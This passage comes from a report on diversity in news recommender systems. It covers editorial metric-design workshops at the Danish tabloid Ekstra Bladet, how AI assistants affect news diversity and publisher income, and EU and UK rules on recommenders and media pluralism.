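If business pressure were the only obstacle, staff with no deadline should be able to turn their editorial values into a working system. Vrijenhoek worked with such staff in four two-hour workshops at Ekstra Bladet, a tabloid that reaches almost 30% of Danes online each week. Only 36% of people surveyed trust it, compared with 85% for the public broadcaster DR.

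Seven to ten people attended each session. Editors and engineers mattered most to the design, but people from business and strategy also took part. They discussed what the newspaper stands for, chose goals for its recommenders and designed metrics. The research team then built rough versions of the metrics using Ekstra Bladet's public dataset and four existing algorithms. The participants tried out these metrics a few months after the earlier sessions.

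They described their newspaper as "fast, understandable, critical and sometimes annoying", and said it should challenge authority, entertain people and "give a voice to the little guy". They also wanted different recommenders in different places. The one on the front page would offer a good mix of current topics, another would help occasional visitors catch up, and the one below each article would simply aim to get people to read as many articles as possible.

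These are the metrics the research team built from the discussions:

| Metric | What it measured | What the staff wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Topic distribution | Distance from the mix of topics on the whole site | A small distance |
| Surprise | Distance from the topics the reader had read before | A large distance |
| Niche interests | Share of articles with few page views | More of them, for interested readers |
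| Newsworthiness | Share of hard news, such as politics and war | A high share at the top of the page |
| Premium content | Share of articles behind the paywall | Some, but not too many |
| Age | Days since publication | Few |
| Page 9 | Who gets the tabloid's photo of a woman in lingerie | Only people who have opened such photos before |

Some of these goals conflict. A list that closely follows a reader's special interests can't also differ greatly from what they have read before. Giving each recommender its own goal is a sensible way to handle this, because one can offer familiar topics and another new ones.

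The participants' best argument for variety was about the brand. One said that a list of nothing but relationship stories might get more page views from some readers, but that Ekstra Bladet would no longer feel like a newspaper with a large mix. This may be the easiest argument for diversity to make to a commercial publisher, because it treats variety as part of the product. But it only supports variety of topics, and a tabloid can cover football, crime, politics and celebrities every day without quoting people from groups such as refugees.

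None of the metrics covers viewpoints. One participant said it was "not our job" to give each political party equal time the way a public broadcaster might. That is a reasonable position for a newspaper that wants to act as a watchdog.

The lack of a metric for speakers is harder to explain. The staff described their newspaper partly as giving a voice to the little guy, which is close to the purpose of Alternative Voices, but no metric in the final list measures how often such people appear. The participants mostly chose qualities that the staff already discuss every day, such as topic, age and news value. A publisher could avoid this gap by checking whether a metric covers each promise in its mission statement.

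### Metrics without an owner

When the participants saw their metrics in use, they usually read the graphs correctly but doubted their interpretations. One said, "I think I'm not clever enough to interpret this." Another wanted to watch the scores for a long time alongside ordinary site statistics, and asked what an editor could do about a poor score. They suggested trying changes on a small group of readers first, so that editors could see the effect of a decision as well as the score.

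They also rejected their own measure of newsworthiness, the share of hard news, once they saw it, because they decided that newsworthiness depends on what is happening that day. Drones had long been a niche topic at Ekstra Bladet but became breaking news when people spotted Russian drones over Copenhagen. A better metric would need an up-to-date list of important topics. When asked who would maintain one, a participant replied that "in Ekstra Bladet, nobody will do that."

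The participants suggested using AI instead. Language models could probably do much of this work now, but the participants also wanted to understand exactly how each metric worked, and a model's judgements are hard to explain fully. Aftenposten has a simpler solution for news value. Its journalists, who know the story, enter a number when they publish an article, which takes a few seconds. The same form could collect the labels for speakers' roles.

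Neither the editors nor the engineers felt that the metrics belonged to them. Several participants spoke with colleagues from the other department for the first time at the workshops. Vrijenhoek recommends that a publisher appoint one person who understands the whole system and can connect the teams, and that it preferably develop the system in-house, because an outside product is unlikely to fit its needs. The metrics also need regular revision.

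Aftenposten did much of this. A group that included a data analyst, a product manager and a deputy manager from the news desk chose the weights and regularly reviewed the results with the newsroom. Others have tried to make conflicts between values visible at the start. In the Reuters Institute's *These Nordic newsrooms pioneered AI independently of Big Tech*, news organisations describe a "values compass" that separates reader, journalistic, business and technical values. Such a chart makes it harder for a team to pretend that it can fully have both a paywall and a wide audience, though the team still has to choose between them.

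### Good for the newspaper, good for society?

Vrijenhoek concludes from the workshops that a recommender reflecting editors' choices doesn't necessarily benefit society. She adds that there may be a limit to what one can expect from a commercial organisation that depends on advertising to survive.

A list could satisfy all seven metrics and still leave out every opponent of the government, or everyone who lives in public housing. One participant said that the staff did not mind bias as long as the newsroom decided what the bias was. The remark was about which types of content to favour, which editors are entitled to decide. But it shows that editorial control mainly protects a newspaper from its software. Readers and the people in the news may also need protection from what the newspaper itself overlooks.

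The workshops covered only one tabloid, and the participants often talked among themselves in Danish, which the moderator doesn't speak. A public broadcaster might well have chosen different metrics. This limits how far the findings apply to publishers in general, but a single newspaper is enough to show that alignment with editors doesn't guarantee a benefit to society.

### Selling balance as a product

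Some companies offer political balance as their product. AllSides, which rates the political leaning of news outlets, displays headlines from the left, centre and right side by side. Ground News, an aggregator that sells subscriptions, shows how many outlets on each side cover a story and points out stories that one side has mostly ignored.

These services show that some people want to compare sides and that a few will pay for it. They are weaker evidence about a general newspaper, whose readers came for other reasons. Few people say they prefer sources that challenge their views, but more prefer sources without a point of view, and they may also like side-by-side coverage.

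A service for comparing outlets also offers only a narrow kind of balance. If left-wing newspapers quote the mayor and right-wing newspapers quote the party leader, the comparison is even but leaves out the refugees. A local newspaper could sell something more useful, such as a subscribers' guide to the shelter dispute in which every group affected by the plan explains its position. That would make diversity a benefit readers can see, whereas they rarely notice a change to a ranking.

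### When an AI assistant delivers the news

All these revenue models assume that people visit the publisher. Columbia Journalism Review reported that by 2024 publishers feared that people who got a short answer from an AI search engine would not read the articles. It also warned that publishers that rely on technology companies' AI are vulnerable to price rises and changes in those companies' priorities.

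AI assistants affect diversity as well as income, because they condense several articles into one answer instead of arranging them as a recommender does. Suppose someone asks whether the school should become a shelter, and the answer gives the mayor's reasons and the tenants' objections but omits the charity's proposal for ordinary homes. The answer looks balanced, yet a reader on the newspaper's own site might have noticed the proposal in fourth place. The newspaper can't reserve a place for it in the assistant's answer.

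When readers get news from an assistant without opening the publisher's page, the effect on income depends on how the publisher is funded. A site funded by advertising earns nothing from those readers unless it has a deal with the assistant's maker. A subscription newspaper may lose occasional visitors who might have become subscribers. A public broadcaster can still fulfil part of its mission if the assistant passes on its reporting accurately, but people who don't know where the information came from may see less reason to fund it.

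Assistants could also widen what people read. A reader can ask what refugees think of a planned shelter, or ask for the best argument against their own opinion, without searching through a week of articles. Like letting readers state their preferences, this mainly helps people who already want other views. Someone who asks only how to stop the shelter might never hear from the people who would live in it.

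A newspaper can offer its own assistant that answers questions from its archive and follows an editorial rule. For a contested local decision, the rule could require the answer to describe each main position, name someone who holds it and link to an article that quotes them. The newspaper could then calculate Representation and Alternative Voices from the speakers in the answers instead of from the recommended articles. The newspaper has much less influence over other companies' assistants, though it could ask for links and named sources when it negotiates a licence for its articles.

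### What European law requires

European law puts more pressure on platforms than on publishers. The EU's Digital Services Act covers "intermediary services" (EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825*, 2022), which generally don't include newspapers recommending their own articles. A comment section normally doesn't change that, because the comments are secondary to the news.

As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, the Act's stricter rules apply only to very large platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The main rules on recommendation and prominence are:

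| Rule | Whom it binds | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Online platforms, except small companies | Explain the main parameters of recommenders |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Very large platforms and search engines | Assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to media pluralism |
| Digital Services Act, Article 38 | Very large platforms and search engines | Offer an option that doesn't use profiling |
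| European Media Freedom Act, Article 5 | Member states and public service media | Independence, stable funding and a plurality of information and opinions |
| European Media Freedom Act, Article 20 | Makers of devices and interfaces for television and radio, from May 2027 | Let people change the default arrangement of services |
| Germany's Interstate Media Treaty | Large intermediaries, such as search engines | Don't unfairly disadvantage journalistic content |
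| UK Media Act 2024 | Major connected-television services | Give public broadcasters' apps a prominent place |

None of these rules requires a commercial newspaper to vary the viewpoints in its recommendations, with good reason, since a government that could set a newspaper's quota of opposing views could also use that power to promote its own views. The Media Freedom Act does recognise people's right to a plurality of editorially independent media, but that right concerns the choice available across the media, much as the liberal model does.

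The duty is strongest for public service media. Article 5 commits them to offering a plurality of information and opinions within their national remit, and governments to funding them adequately and predictably. It doesn't mention recommenders, but broadcasters seeking money for a diverse one can argue that a varied archive doesn't fulfil this duty if their software shows each person only a small part of it.

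Even on large platforms, the rules do little to promote diversity directly. *Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes* (2023) calls the requirements for recommenders weak and limited, and doubts that a few vague sentences about parameters will educate or empower anyone. Switching off profiling doesn't necessarily make recommendations more diverse either. The replacement might be a list of the most-clicked articles, and showing people views they haven't read about generally requires their reading history.

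The profiling rule could indirectly reduce newspapers' advertising income. According to *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), the rule also covers personalised ads, and an advertising network large enough to count as a very large platform would have to offer a version without profiling. Newspapers that sell space through such a network might earn less from readers who choose that version.

The European Commission has started to enforce the Act. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) cites a €120 million fine against X and a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaks the rules. Neither case was about a lack of diverse viewpoints, though the TikTok case concerns a recommender that keeps people watching. The DSA Observatory's *Reclaiming the Algorithm* (2026) describes stronger enforcement, the coming revision of the Act and a new Digital Fairness Act as further opportunities.

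### A right to constructive optimisation

Naudts, Veale and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Right to Constructive Optimization* that very large platforms perform a public function, which gives people a claim on them as citizens and not only as consumers. They conclude that a platform should respect people's interests when it decides what its recommender will optimise, instead of presenting its own interests as personalisation.

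The proposal draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young for two values that recommenders should promote. Self-determination means having a say in the conditions that shape one's life, and self-development means being able to use one's abilities and express one's experience where others will listen. In the shelter example, refugees would need a realistic chance of reaching people outside their own group, as well as an account and permission to post.

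*A Right to Constructive Optimization* adds the conditions of inclusivity, political equality, reasonableness and publicity. Vrijenhoek highlights its requirement that communities have a meaningful choice between algorithms and a say in designing and evaluating them, with particular attention to marginalised groups. This would involve the people whom a metric such as Alternative Voices is supposed to help, and they are more likely than engineers to notice when a label misdescribes them.

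The right is a proposal, so nobody can enforce it in court. Naudts and colleagues want to use it as a standard for interpreting and improving existing law. It is a better guide to diversity than a duty to list parameters, but much vaguer. Two regulators could agree that a platform should support self-development but disagree about how often the refugees' posts should appear. Giving either regulator the final decision would create some of the same dangers as a government quota for newspapers.

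A newspaper falls outside the proposal but could adopt part of it at little cost. Before launching its recommender, it could invite public housing tenants, refugees and ordinary subscribers to examine sample lists and say who is missing. The Ekstra Bladet workshops involved only staff, and Vrijenhoek suggests including readers in later ones, once there are working examples for them to criticise.
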